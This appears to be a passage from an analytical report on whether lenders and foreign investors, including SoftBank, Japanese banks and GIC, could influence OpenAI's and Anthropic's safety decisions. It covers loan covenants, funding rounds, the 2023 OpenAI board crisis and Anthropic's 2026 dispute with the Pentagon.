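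Japanese public finance is also helping to power a data centre for OpenAI in Ohio. WCPO's *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio* reports that $33 billion from the trade deal between the United States and Japan will pay for 9.2 gigawatts of gas-fired generation there to power the data centre. Under a memorandum that the two governments signed in September 2025, the American president chooses the projects that receive this money. Japan can decline to fund a project, but it then risks higher tariffs.

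SoftBank is planning a third set of sites in France, with 5 gigawatts of total power. It had no tenant for them in September, although the French government had fast-tracked grid connections for two of the sites.

### How a site loan works

Banks fund many of these sites through project finance. They lend to a separate company whose only business is owning one data centre, and that company repays them from the rent. SoftBank expects to use this method with "non-recourse" loans, so the lenders generally cannot pursue SoftBank if the site company fails to pay.

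In October 2025, JPMorgan and MUFG led a debt financing for Vantage's two campuses. Press reports put it at $38 billion, with $23.25 billion for the Texas campus and $14.75 billion for the one in Wisconsin. In such financings, the lead banks usually agree the terms and then sell parts of the loan to other lenders. The site company receives the money in instalments as the building goes up, and uses it to pay the builders.

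When a building is ready, Oracle installs its equipment and starts paying rent. OpenAI pays Oracle for computing under a separate contract. The site company uses Oracle's rent to cover its running costs, then the interest and repayments it owes the banks, and then any reserves that the loan requires. Vantage and its investors receive what is left.

MUFG has a contract with the site company, which leases the site to Oracle, and Oracle has a contract with OpenAI. If OpenAI stopped paying Oracle, Oracle would still owe the rent. MUFG therefore has to study Oracle's finances closely, but it has less reason to study OpenAI's and hardly any to study how OpenAI tests its models.

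At SB Energy's sites OpenAI is the direct tenant, so its ability to pay matters more to the lenders. For the Ohio site, Nvidia has agreed to support OpenAI's credit on at least 4.25 gigawatts of the lease, which should reassure lenders who doubt that OpenAI can pay rent for 20 years. Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Signs 20-Year 10-Gigawatt Ohio Data Center Lease Backed By Nvidia*, reports that Nvidia will also invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy and become the site's exclusive chip supplier. A bank could also attach terms to its financing, but it has no product to sell to the site and would normally ask only for better protection of its loan.

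### What happens when a site earns too little

A common covenant in project finance sets a minimum debt service cover ratio, which is a site's income after running costs divided by the payments due on its debt. A hypothetical loan contract might require a ratio of at least 1.2. If the site earns $1.2 billion a year after running costs and owes its lenders $0.9 billion a year, its ratio is 1.33 (1.2 ÷ 0.9), so it meets the requirement and its owner can receive the remaining $300 million.

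| Income | Debt payments | Ratio | Left over | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.20bn | $0.90bn | 1.33 | $0.30bn | the owner receives its money |
| $1.08bn | $0.90bn | 1.20 | $0.18bn | the site company just meets the covenant |
| $1.00bn | $0.90bn | 1.11 | $0.10bn | the site company breaks the covenant but can still pay its lenders |
| $0.80bn | $0.90bn | 0.89 | –$0.10bn | the site company cannot pay in full from its income |

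The site would break the covenant if its income fell by just over 10%, but it could lose a quarter of its income and still make its debt payments. The lenders can therefore step in well before they lose anything. Higher interest rates could also break the covenant. If the site had borrowed $10 billion at a variable rate, a rise of one percentage point would add $100 million to its annual payments and bring the ratio down to exactly 1.2.

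Contracts differ in what each breach allows. Many let the lenders hold back the owner's money at one ratio and treat the loan as in default only at a lower one. The main powers are:

- refusing to pay out further instalments, which can stop construction;
- blocking payments to the owner and keeping the cash in reserve or using it to reduce the debt;
- demanding immediate repayment of the whole loan;
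- taking over the site company, usually by seizing its shares, and then running or selling the site.

All four fall on the site company and its owner. Tenants as large as Oracle and OpenAI can usually stay when a building changes hands if they pay their rent, because they insist on that protection before they sign. If the lenders took over the Milam site, they would become OpenAI's landlord and want the rent as much as SB Energy did. Evicting OpenAI would leave them with an expensive building and no chips, since the chips belong to the tenant.

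The public terms of the loans for these sites and to SoftBank do not cover OpenAI's models, safety tests or release decisions. The full contracts are private and could include a clause that does, but a lender would have little commercial reason to write one. Banks attach environmental standards to many project loans, so they could in principle attach other standards.

A pause in training would not break a cover-ratio covenant as long as OpenAI kept paying rent. But on the hypothetical site above, a three-month pause would cost OpenAI at least $300 million in rent for computers it was not using for training. If a long pause cut OpenAI's revenue so far that it missed its rent, the lenders would step in and want the revenue restored. Long leases therefore support the dependence view, because they make caution more expensive even though no banker has asked OpenAI to hurry.

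### The loans to SoftBank

The best-documented Japanese bank lending connected to OpenAI went to SoftBank, which has published the lenders and main terms. SoftBank signed an unsecured $40 billion bridge loan with JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Mizuho, SMBC and MUFG on 27 March 2026, according to SoftBank Group's *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). The loan was due on 25 March 2027. Another 21 lenders later joined, which spread the risk.

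SoftBank had cut the balance of its $30 billion loan to $25.9 billion by September and set 15 September as the date to repay the rest, according to SoftBank Group's *Early Repayment of Bridge Loans* (2026). The banks got their money back six months early and lost whatever influence the loan had given them.

SoftBank found it much harder to borrow against its OpenAI shares. In April it asked for a $10 billion margin loan, which is a loan secured by shares the borrower owns. The Paypers' *SoftBank seeks USD 10 bln OpenAI-backed loan* reported talks about an interest rate of roughly 7.88%, or $788 million a year on the full amount. Several creditors objected to SoftBank's valuation of the shares, and in May SoftBank cut its target to as little as $6 billion, according to TNW's *SoftBank cuts OpenAI-backed margin loan target by 40% to $6bn* (2026). OpenAI was a private company, so no market price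 could settle the disagreement. Investors had just valued it at $852 billion, but lenders could not be sure that anyone would buy a large block of shares at that valuation in a crisis.

The loan talks resumed when SoftBank offered a corporate guarantee, which lets the banks pursue SoftBank itself if the OpenAI shares don't cover the loan (Stanciuc, 2026, *SoftBank revives $10bn OpenAI-backed loan with a new sweetener for lenders*). SoftBank signed for the full $10 billion in August. The lead arrangers of the two-year loan were Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, Apollo, SMBC and an American arm of Mizuho, according to Mint's *SoftBank secures $10 billion margin loan backed by OpenAI stake*.

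Accounts differ on what the lenders could seize if SoftBank defaulted. Semafor's *Masa Son doubles down on AI bets* (2026) describes the OpenAI stake as the collateral, while Observer reported that SoftBank put up cash and did not pledge the shares. Even if the lenders could take the shares, they would get a minority holding in a company whose directors the OpenAI Foundation appoints.

Semafor also points out that SoftBank had bought part of the stake with an earlier loan from many of the same lenders. Of the five banks that signed the bridge loan, all but MUFG also arranged the loan against the shares, directly or through an affiliate. Within weeks, according to TNW's *SoftBank seeks a second $10bn loan against its OpenAI stake*, SoftBank was seeking another $10 billion against the shares and considering a bond sale of up to $20 billion to refinance its OpenAI borrowing.

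SoftBank Group already had about ¥24.7 trillion ($154 billion) of interest-bearing debt on 31 March, including the debts of subsidiaries such as its telecoms company, according to its *Financial Report 2026*. SoftBank's finance costs reached ¥461.9 billion in the three months to September, about 60% of the total for the whole previous financial year, according to *SoftBank Quartalszahlen*, an article on a German investor site.

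Lenders often judge a company like SoftBank by its loan-to-value ratio, which is its debt as a share of the value of its investments. SoftBank's policy is to keep the ratio below 25% in normal times, and it reported 17% at the end of March. The rating agency S&P calculated 33% because it counts margin loans that SoftBank leaves out, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *SoftBank's AI Funding Plans to Face Reckoning at Earnings*. S&P expected its own figure to fall to between 20% and 25% by June. The 25% limit is SoftBank's own rule, so exceeding it does not by itself give a lender any rights.

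### Over whom the lenders gained power

The lenders used their bargaining power over SoftBank well. They held out for about four months on the share-backed loan and got a guarantee from the whole group. They also made SoftBank agree to add cash or repay early if OpenAI's value dropped sharply.

The guarantee may have weakened the banks' interest in OpenAI, because they can now rely on SoftBank's other assets, including its holdings in Arm and Intel. Without it, they would have depended on the value of the OpenAI shares and would have had good reason to ask how the company was run. A banker would now find it harder to justify asking about safety testing at OpenAI as a way of protecting the loan.

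The repayment clause still links the loan to OpenAI through the value of its shares. SoftBank might have to find cash if OpenAI delayed a model and investors marked the shares down sharply, but the clause would not apply if OpenAI released a dangerous model and the shares rose. A serious accident could trigger the clause, though only after the harm had happened and investors had noticed.

The trigger may also work late. SoftBank did not change its valuation of OpenAI between March and September, even though listed AI companies were under pressure in the summer. Evidence of a private company's value comes mainly from new funding rounds and share sales. Unless the loan sets its own method of valuation, a steady decline in OpenAI's prospects could go unrecorded for months and then appear as a single large fall in its valuation. The lenders would then demand cash from SoftBank all at once, probably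 when SoftBank's own shares were falling too.

SoftBank might then have to cut its spending on OpenAI or on the Ohio site. By November its shares were more than 50% below their June peak, and the cost of insuring its debt against default was at its highest in years, according to IANS's *SoftBank Reports $7.1 Billion Quarterly Loss As AI Investment Concerns Weigh* (2026). Pressure from SoftBank's lenders could therefore leave OpenAI short of money, especially if it couldn't find another backer.

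### What research on creditors suggests

Economists have found that creditors can change how a company behaves long before it goes bankrupt. Greg Nini, David Smith and Amir Sufi's *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value* (2012) examined the regulatory filings of American non-financial companies from 1996 to 2008. Each year, between 10% and 20% of them reported breaking a financial covenant. After a breach, companies cut their investment in equipment and buildings, made fewer acquisitions, reduced their debt, paid less to shareholders and replaced their chief executives more often.

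The lenders usually got these results through negotiation. After a breach, a lender can demand repayment, or agree not to if the company accepts tighter terms. Nini, Smith and Sufi found that the changes in investment and borrowing coincided with new, stricter loan agreements. Companies' operating results and share prices then improved on average, which suggests that the lenders had stopped some wasteful spending.

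An earlier paper by the same three economists, *Creditor Control Rights and Firm Investment Policy* (2009), found that 32% of the bank loan agreements in its sample limited the borrower's capital spending. Lenders were more likely to demand a limit as the borrower's credit got worse. This shows that banks will set rules on how a company is run, as well as when it must repay.

These findings apply best to SoftBank. Like the companies in the studies, it borrows heavily in its own name and could have to accept limits on new investment in return for more time to repay. Such limits might reduce its future spending on OpenAI.

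They apply less well to a site company, which has one building and a long lease. Its lenders can stop payments to the owner, but the company makes no acquisitions and has no strategy to change. The tenant has broken no covenant with the banks and does not have to negotiate with them.

OpenAI has some bank debt facilities of its own. In October 2024 it announced a $4 billion revolving credit facility, which lets it borrow and repay as needed, with nine banks including SMBC. If OpenAI broke a covenant, these banks could press it directly, as lenders pressed the companies in the studies. But $4 billion is small beside the $122 billion that OpenAI secured from investors in 2026, and with that much money it could repay the banks and cancel the facility. The banks would have more leverage if OpenAI ran short of cash and needed them.

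Even then, creditors' demands would only partly suit a government worried about AI safety. The companies in the studies spent less after a breach, so a lab under pressure from its banks might train fewer large models. But banks press for cuts in whatever earns too little to repay them, and safety research earns nothing directly. A lab could respond by keeping its most profitable products on schedule and cutting the staff who test them. The studies did not cover safety, so they cannot show which effect would be larger.

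### What Japanese regulators limit

Japan's Financial Services Agency supervises MUFG, SMBC and Mizuho, and the Bank of Japan also examines them. The rule most directly relevant to these loans is the large exposure limit, which normally bars a bank from having more than 25% of its Tier 1 capital (mainly shareholders' equity and retained profits) at risk with one borrower and its connected companies. For example, a bank with $100 billion of Tier 1 capital could lend SoftBank and its connected companies up to $25 billion.

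If the five original lenders had split the $40 billion bridge loan equally, each would have had $8 billion at risk before other lenders joined. A loan to SB Energy's site company would normally count towards the same limit, even if it was non-recourse, because SoftBank controls SB Energy.

Other borrowers are harder to classify. SoftBank agreed in December 2025 to buy DigitalBridge, an investment manager whose companies include Vantage, and expected to complete the purchase in the second half of 2026, according to TelecomTV. DigitalBridge would remain separately managed. After the purchase, a bank that had lent to both SoftBank and Vantage would have to decide whether to treat them as connected.

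Under the international standard behind Japan's rule, banks should also look for economic dependence between borrowers when their exposure to one of them exceeds 5% of Tier 1 capital. If OpenAI could not pay its bills, SoftBank's investment would lose value, SB Energy would lose its tenant, and Oracle would lose a major customer. A Japanese bank could have separate loans to SoftBank, SB Energy's site company and an Oracle landlord that all depended partly on OpenAI. Supervisors have good reason to ask the banks how much they would lose if OpenAI could not pay. They would learn a lot about OpenAI's importance to Japanese finance, but they could not learn from the banks whether its next model was safe, because the loans do not entitle the banks to that information.

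## Whether the labs could replace the money

Banks and foreign funds have few legal rights over what the labs do, but a lab may still give way to an investor whose money it needs. Suppose a fund will join a lab's next round only if the lab delays a model. Call the cost of that delay to the lab c, the extra cost of raising the money elsewhere r, and the lab's estimate of the chance that the fund would really refuse p. The lab does better to agree when

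c < p × r

If replacing the fund would cost $4 billion and the lab puts the chance of a refusal at one in four, it should accept any delay that costs less than $1 billion.

A fund's own interests largely determine p. If refusing would hurt the fund more than giving way, the lab has little reason to believe the threat. Timing also matters, because a lab can spend the money it has received whatever the investor thinks later. SoftBank paid OpenAI its last instalment on 1 October, so it can now withhold money only from a later round.

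### SoftBank's share of OpenAI's money

SoftBank supplied $30 billion of OpenAI's $122 billion round in 2026, about a quarter. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank together committed the first $110 billion, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). About two dozen other investors supplied the remaining $12 billion, roughly $500 million each on average. OpenAI would have struggled to replace any of the three large investors quickly, but it could have lost a pension fund's $500 million without much harm.

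SoftBank has supplied at least $60 billion of the $174 billion OpenAI has raised since March 2025, or about 34%. SoftBank's contribution includes $30 billion of the $41 billion round in 2025. The $174 billion also includes $11 billion that investors had paid into OpenAI's latest round by 6 November 2026, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. The 34% assumes that none of this $11 billion came from SoftBank. SoftBank's share would be lower if earlier rounds, in which Microsoft was the main backer, were counted, but OpenAI has not published a total for all the capital it has raised.

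| SoftBank's money | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| $30bn | OpenAI's 2026 round, $122bn | 25% |
| $60bn | OpenAI's rounds since March 2025, $174bn | 34% |
| $64.6bn | OpenAI's computing commitments to 2030, about $750bn | 9% |

The $750 billion figure comes from a Wall Street Journal report that Hindustan Times carried as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). In July, The Information put OpenAI's chip and data-centre commitments at more than $665 billion. If the two counts cover the same contracts, those commitments grew by up to $85 billion in five months, which is more than SoftBank's total investment in the company.

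$750 billion spread evenly over 2027 to 2030 would be about $188 billion a year. OpenAI has told investors it expects $105 billion in revenue in 2027, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), so it will probably need outside money for years. The payment schedule is private and probably rises over time, which would make the early years easier. Suppliers also carry part of the cost. Oracle raised $20 billion in November and says its contract with OpenAI is now fully funded, as CNA's *Oracle says OpenAI infrastructure deal is fully funded after final capital raise* reported. OpenAI can pay for those data centres as it uses them instead of funding their construction.

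### Foreign money at Anthropic

Anthropic depends much less on any one foreign investor. GIC's stake is the only one with a published estimate. GIC paid about $4.5 billion, which is about 3% of the $141.1 billion Anthropic had raised before its listing. If Temasek, the Qatar Investment Authority, MGX, Ontario Teachers', Brookfield and Baillie Gifford had each invested as much, which is probably an overestimate, they and GIC would together have supplied $31.5 billion, or 22%.

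American technology companies and the public market have since reduced that share. Google bought $10 billion of shares at the listing, more than twice what GIC is thought to have paid over three rounds, and the public bought about $81 billion. Zinner estimates that Anthropic will keep about $117 billion after fees, including the proceeds from the underwriters' extra shares. That brings GIC's share of all the money raised below 2% and, on the same generous assumption, the seven funds' share to 12%.

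Part of the listing money replaced funding that came with conditions. Google had offered Anthropic another $20 billion subject to conditions, and its share purchase reduced that offer to $10 billion. AMD's $2.5 billion purchase counted towards the $5 billion it had promised to invest as Anthropic put its chips to use. Anthropic received this $12.5 billion without first meeting the conditions. If suppliers of scarce chips will waive their conditions to buy shares early, a fund that offers only money would find it harder to keep its own.

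Anthropic has commitments of roughly $900 billion over many years, but the $117 billion would cover about one and a half times what is due in the twelve months after September. Anthropic was worth about $1.6 trillion on 3 December, according to finanzen.at's *OpenAI-Aktie* (2026). At that price it could raise another $20 billion by issuing about 1.3% more shares. So the soft power that Dario Amodei expected repeat investors to have is weak at Anthropic for now. GIC probably had more of it in February 2026, when it led a $30 billion round and Anthropic could not yet sell shares to the public.

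### When OpenAI found money harder to raise

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Targets $750 Billion Valuation in Next Funding Round* describes an OpenAI round that closed in August 2025 as five times oversubscribed, meaning that investors asked for five times the shares on offer. Under SoftBank's 2025 deal, OpenAI could lose up to $20 billion if it did not change how it divided its profits. By August, OpenAI might have found much of that money elsewhere, so the threat was weaker than it had looked in March. However, the oversubscription figure may describe only the part of the round that was open to other investors, and $20 billion is a lot to replace.

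By autumn 2026 OpenAI was struggling to raise money. In September it hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more. Rai (2026), in *Why is OpenAI lowering its valuation to $1.25 trn*, reported that some investors resisted the price and that OpenAI lowered its target to $1.25 trillion in October. About a week later it also cut the amount to $20 billion. It got $11 billion in November, and on 1 December it was still looking for the other $9 billion and had given investors more time. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*, reported that one financial adviser told the Financial Times that not a single wealthy client was interested, and described "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors.

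Technology shares were falling at the time, and Anthropic's listing competed for the same money. OpenAI had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in its latest quarter, against $567 million at Anthropic. Its annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal forecast. Borrowing would be expensive because OpenAI has no credit rating from the main agencies.

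OpenAI had also ruled out going public that year. In September Altman called a listing "ill-advised" because the company needed more time for work on safety and alignment. If that was the main reason, OpenAI's caution made it more dependent on private investors, who could have made further caution a condition of investing.

The price cut gives an idea of how much the investors could have asked for. Mint's *OpenAI cuts valuation target by $150 bn to $1.25 tn* (2026) reports that the $1.25 trillion valuation excludes the new money, so investors who put in $20 billion get 1.57% of the company (20 ÷ 1,270). At $1.4 trillion they would have got 1.41% (20 ÷ 1,420). The lower price costs existing shareholders about 0.17% of OpenAI, or $2.1 billion. OpenAI takes in nearly $1 billion a week, so a safety condition would have cost more than the price cut if it lost the company more than about two weeks'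 revenue.

This probably understates what investors could have obtained, because a lower valuation also reduces the value of employees' shares and sets a poor precedent for the listing. But OpenAI said it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, so it could manage for some time without the missing $9 billion, which would cover only about two months of operating losses at the latest rate.

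Two funds willing to invest as much as GIC put into Anthropic could have filled the gap. They could probably have asked for a small concession, such as a board observer or early briefings on safety tests. Giving them a veto over releases would have been much worse for OpenAI than finding other investors.

The investors in the strongest position came from the United Arab Emirates. An Emirati group including MGX was likely to be the largest participant, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Funding Target Cut By $10 Billion As AI Slumps* (2026). MGX could credibly refuse to invest because it owns shares in OpenAI's rivals, and the UAE can also offer computing capacity, which is harder to replace than cash. Rai reported that the deal might give OpenAI first refusal on new capacity that its partners build there. OpenAI could turn the capacity down, so the UAE would gain a likely customer but no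 guarantee. Published accounts of the talks mention no condition on testing or releases and don't identify which side asked for the computing clause.

### What SoftBank would lose by walking away

SoftBank also planned to take part in the round, and it needed the round to succeed more than any of the others did. It reported a stake in OpenAI worth $99.6 billion at the end of September. Adding the last $10 billion at cost brings the stake to $109.6 billion, $45 billion more than the $64.6 billion SoftBank paid. If OpenAI lost 20% of its value, SoftBank would lose $21.9 billion, which is nearly half the gain and about three times the $7.1 billion net loss it reported for July to September, and a 41% fall would erase the gain.

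If the round valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, SoftBank's stake would be worth about $160 billion, some $50 billion more than before, although its accountants might use a lower figure for its particular shares. SoftBank would risk losing that increase if it helped cause the round to fail, so it has good reason to buy shares even if OpenAI refuses all its requests.

OpenAI's weight in SoftBank's assets depends on the measure and the date. In March SoftBank valued the stake at $79.6 billion, according to the website Envalith. That was 21% of the $380 billion in total assets reported in SoftBank Group's *財務レポート 2026* (2026), which include everything its subsidiaries own, such as its telecoms network. Investors pay more attention to net asset value, the value of SoftBank's holdings minus its net debt. SoftBank Group's *Fiscal 2025 in review* (2026) gives this as ¥40.1 trillion in March, and at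 160 yen to the dollar the OpenAI stake was about a third of it.

By June, SoftBank's OpenAI stake was only about a fifth of its net asset value, which had risen to ¥72.3 trillion. The chip designer Arm made up 60% of SoftBank's holdings by then, according to SoftBank Group's *Net Asset Value per Share* (2026). Net asset value then fell to ¥58.3 trillion by SoftBank's estimate, according to Quartr's *SoftBank Group (9984) Q1 2027 earnings summary* (2026), and OpenAI's share went back above a quarter. SoftBank could therefore survive a fall in OpenAI's value, but a fall in Arm at the same time would be much more dangerous.

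SoftBank would struggle to sell its stake in OpenAI. Nico Rosti, an independent researcher, said the holding "cannot be sold at a screen price", according to IANS. OpenAI's current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025. SoftBank would need about 17 sales of that size to sell its whole stake, and news that it was selling would push the price down. Lenders were already reluctant to rely on the shares, since they made SoftBank guarantee its $10 billion loan.

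To build this position, SoftBank gave up assets that were easier to sell. In 2025 it sold its $5.8 billion stake in Nvidia, and its chief financial officer, Yoshimitsu Goto, said the group had to sell existing holdings to pay for OpenAI (Quartz, *SoftBank cashes out $5.8bn Nvidia stake to pay for OpenAI bet*). SoftBank is also OpenAI's landlord (Singh, 2026, *OpenAI Is SoftBank’s Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?*), so damaging OpenAI would put SoftBank's own rent at risk.

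OpenAI's managers can see all of this, so they have little reason to believe that SoftBank would walk away. They also have less reason to expect another $30 billion from it, because its share price has halved since June and its borrowing costs have risen. In the formula, SoftBank's p is close to zero. Its r was very large when it was promising $30 billion at a time, but is probably much smaller now.

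### The case for pressing from inside

An investor who cannot leave has a stronger motive to speak up because, as Hirschman argued, complaining is all it can do. Suppose independent testing would reduce by two percentage points the chance of an accident that halved OpenAI's value. SoftBank would lose $54.8 billion in such an accident, so the testing would be worth about $1.1 billion to it. For an investor with a $1 billion stake, the same testing would be worth $10 million. SoftBank could afford to hire its own experts and send Son to argue the case in person, while the smaller investor would probably leave the work to somebody else.

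But a delay that cut OpenAI's value by 1% would also cost SoftBank about $1.1 billion. So SoftBank would want the testing only if it barely slowed OpenAI down, or if SoftBank thought an accident was more likely than in this example.

Hirschman also thought that people listen more to a complaint when the person making it could leave. SoftBank cannot easily leave, and complaining in public could be expensive. If criticism from OpenAI's largest known foreign investor took 5% off the company's value, SoftBank would lose $5.5 billion. It therefore has good reason to complain only in private, where OpenAI can ignore it without anyone noticing. SoftBank's dependence on OpenAI gives it a reason to ask for more care but few ways to insist on it. It could succeed if OpenAI's directors already had doubts, since a well-informed partner's view might decide the matter.

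### Whether a listing would help outside holders

OpenAI now aims to list in the first half of 2027. A listing would give SoftBank a daily price for its shares and a market in which to sell them, which would make its threat to leave more believable. SoftBank still could not sell its stake quickly, because the stake is worth more than all the shares Anthropic sold in November in the largest public offering ever, and a company that lists usually bars existing holders from selling for several months. SoftBank would also lose any special rights attached to its preferred shares.

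A smaller fund could sell more easily, but the sale would have less effect. GIC's holding in Anthropic would be worth about $22 billion at the price on 3 December, but selling it would hurt Anthropic only if that lowered the share price shortly before the company sold more shares. Anthropic's stock fell below its $83 offer price at one point and was 45% above it by early December, so the price moves a great deal even when GIC isn't selling.

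Listing also makes every investor easier to replace. A private lab negotiates with a few dozen investors at a time, and each of them can see how badly it needs the money. A listed lab can sell shares to anyone with a brokerage account, so if a fund refuses to buy unless the lab accepts an audit, another buyer will usually take its place. Shareholders can more easily tell when a listed lab is short of money, but they all learn it at the same time.

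Listing makes it easier for investors to sell their shares, but it reduces the bargaining power of any fund that hoped to be asked for more money. Funds are therefore better placed to ask for conditions in the months before OpenAI lists than afterward. A market slump could restore some of that bargaining power. A listed lab whose shares had fallen sharply might turn to a few large funds for money, as OpenAI did this autumn, and those funds could then negotiate terms that ordinary shareholders cannot.

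## What investors have done when safety or direction was at stake

In the two best-documented crises at frontier labs, investors tried to protect the lab's business. In 2023 they worked to bring back OpenAI's chief executive after the board dismissed him, and in 2026 they urged Anthropic to calm a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. Some shareholders of listed technology companies have pressed for more caution, usually by proposing that the company report on the harm AI might do, but these proposals have fallen far short of a majority.

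### OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's non-profit voted 4–0 to dismiss Sam Altman. The directors relied partly on a report by a fellow director, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. According to Piedmont Exedra (2026), a local news site that covered Sutskever's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he accused Altman of a pattern of lying and of creating an environment unsuited to developing safe AGI. Safety was therefore part of the dispute, though the board's public complaint was only that Altman had not been "consistently candid".

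The venture capital firms had no vote on the matter. Most had bought their stakes that April in a $300 million share sale that valued OpenAI at $29 billion. The deal gave them a part of the profits but "limited leverage at the company and no actual control" (Mathews, 2023, *OpenAI's venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table*). A new sale at a valuation of $86 billion was under way when the board acted. On paper, the April stakes had nearly tripled in value, but they might become worthless if Altman and the staff left.

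Thrive Capital, Khosla Ventures and Tiger Global worked to bring Altman back, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Investors, Led by Thrive, Angle to Bring Back Altman*. Two unnamed sources told Mathews that some firms were also considering suing the directors, though it was unclear what they would allege. Altman returned before the firms had to decide.

Microsoft had invested $13 billion and could offer jobs, computing power and a licence to OpenAI's technology. Its part in the crisis is better documented because some of Altman's text messages later became public. Internal Tech Emails' *Directionally very bad* reproduces Altman's exchange with Mira Murati, the interim chief executive, on Sunday 19 November. That morning one director wanted until the end of the day to work out an agreement. Altman told Murati that he and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had rejected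 the delay and thought it was time to prepare a "plan b". That evening Murati told him that the directors wanted a new chief executive that night and did not care if everyone quit. She brought Nadella into the talks, hoping he could change their minds.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, could not persuade OpenAI's board to reinstate Sam Altman. Just before midnight on Sunday, he announced that Microsoft was hiring Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft then offered jobs to the rest of the staff. By Monday evening, nearly all of OpenAI's more than 700 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. The board reinstated him five days after dismissing him. Ilya Sutskever, a board member, voted for his return because he feared that the instability would destroy OpenAI.

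Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, testified that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus for us", according to California Insider. She said it made the employees' threat to leave more believable and so gave Altman more leverage. The order of events fits her testimony. By Murati's account, the prospect of mass resignations had not moved the directors on Sunday evening, but it did two days later, when the staff had jobs at Microsoft to go to. Microsoft had no vote on the board, but its offer had made the directors think OpenAI was more likely to lose its staff.

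The staff may have mattered more than Microsoft, since the board gave way to their threat. But investors also had influence over the staff. A pending sale of employees' shares, at a valuation of $86 billion, would probably have collapsed without Altman, so employees hoping to sell had a financial reason to want him back. Nobody has shown how many signed for that reason.

Nadella described his aims in commercial terms. He wanted to reassure Microsoft's customers, and to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a rival company or joining Google or xAI, according to Courthouse News. When OpenAI was choosing a new board, he objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a venture investor who had been an Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation. Nadella told the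 court that Altman and other insiders had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it, according to the technology news site GeekWire. California Insider wrote that he "vetoed" candidates, which is too strong if the board was free to disagree. Still, the board that OpenAI listed in 2025 included Desmond-Hellmann and neither of the people he had opposed.

The trial also revealed contractual rights that Microsoft held. It could place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI, and will later be entitled to place one for every ten OpenAI employees. Piedmont Exedra reported that Microsoft also gained a part in "major decisions" affecting the sale of OpenAI's technology. Delaying a model's release could well be such a decision, so Microsoft may have had a formal way to object to a delay. A middle power would value the right to place staff inside a lab, but Microsoft got that right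 in return for building supercomputers as well as providing money.

The investors named in these accounts are all American. SoftBank did not invest in OpenAI until September 2024, and it would have had trouble doing what Microsoft did. It could perhaps have offered the staff jobs, but it had no licence to the models and lacked the computers to keep developing them. The venture firms, whose position was closer to that of a foreign fund today, wanted the same result as Microsoft, but there is little sign that they could have achieved it alone.

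### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted AI companies with defence contracts to allow "all lawful uses" of their models. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to label the company a "supply-chain risk", and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products within six months. Hegseth said the label would force all government contractors to stop using Anthropic's technology in any of their work. Anthropic replied that he had no legal power to apply the label beyond defence contracts.

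The threat put a lot of revenue at risk. Businesses supplied about 80% of Anthropic's annualised revenue of about $19 billion, or some $15 billion a year. Reuters' *Anthropic investors push to de-escalate Pentagon clash over AI safeguards*, published on 4 March, cited seven unnamed people who said that investors were trying to contain the damage. Dario Amodei had discussed the dispute with major backers, including Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive. The venture firms Lightspeed and Iconiq had contacted Anthropic's executives, and one source said the firms were also talking to other investors about solutions. Some investors approached people they knew in the Trump administration.

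These investors wanted Anthropic to avoid the ban. Reuters did not report that any of them asked Amodei to drop the two exceptions, although some complained that he had antagonised Pentagon officials instead of cultivating them. Others thought he could no longer give in without alienating employees and the many consumers who had come to Claude because of his stance. Claude was then the most downloaded free app in Apple's store. Those investors therefore had a commercial reason to accept a position they might otherwise have opposed.

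Investors said almost nothing in public. Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side when the company came up at a meeting with Hegseth, according to two unnamed people cited in *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026). One investor told Albergotti that speaking out might make matters worse, and another said Anthropic had asked its backers to keep quiet. An investor's silence in such a dispute may therefore be a favour to the lab, and doesn't by itself show disapproval or indifference.

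The only public document from this side was a 4 March letter from the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Nvidia and OpenAI. The council expressed concern about using the supply-chain label in a contract dispute, but it did not name Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Big Tech Group Supports Anthropic in Pentagon Fight* (2026).

Amodei told investors on 3 March that the company would keep looking for a solution with the Pentagon but could not "in good conscience" accept the demand. The investors' efforts did not end the dispute. The government applied the label, Anthropic went to court, and a three-judge panel ruled 2–1. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

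GIC had more reason than most to call Amodei that week, since it and Coatue had just led Anthropic's $30 billion round. Neither Reuters nor Albergotti named GIC or any other foreign fund among the investors who called him. Many of their sources were unnamed, though, so GIC may have been one of the other investors whom Lightspeed and Iconiq consulted. In May, with the dispute still unsettled, GIC co-led Anthropic's $65 billion round. Anthropic had defied its own government on a question of safety and still raised more than twice as much as in February, so the soft power that Amodei had feared from repeat investors did not hurt its fundraising after this refusal.

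### New money for xAI and OpenAI

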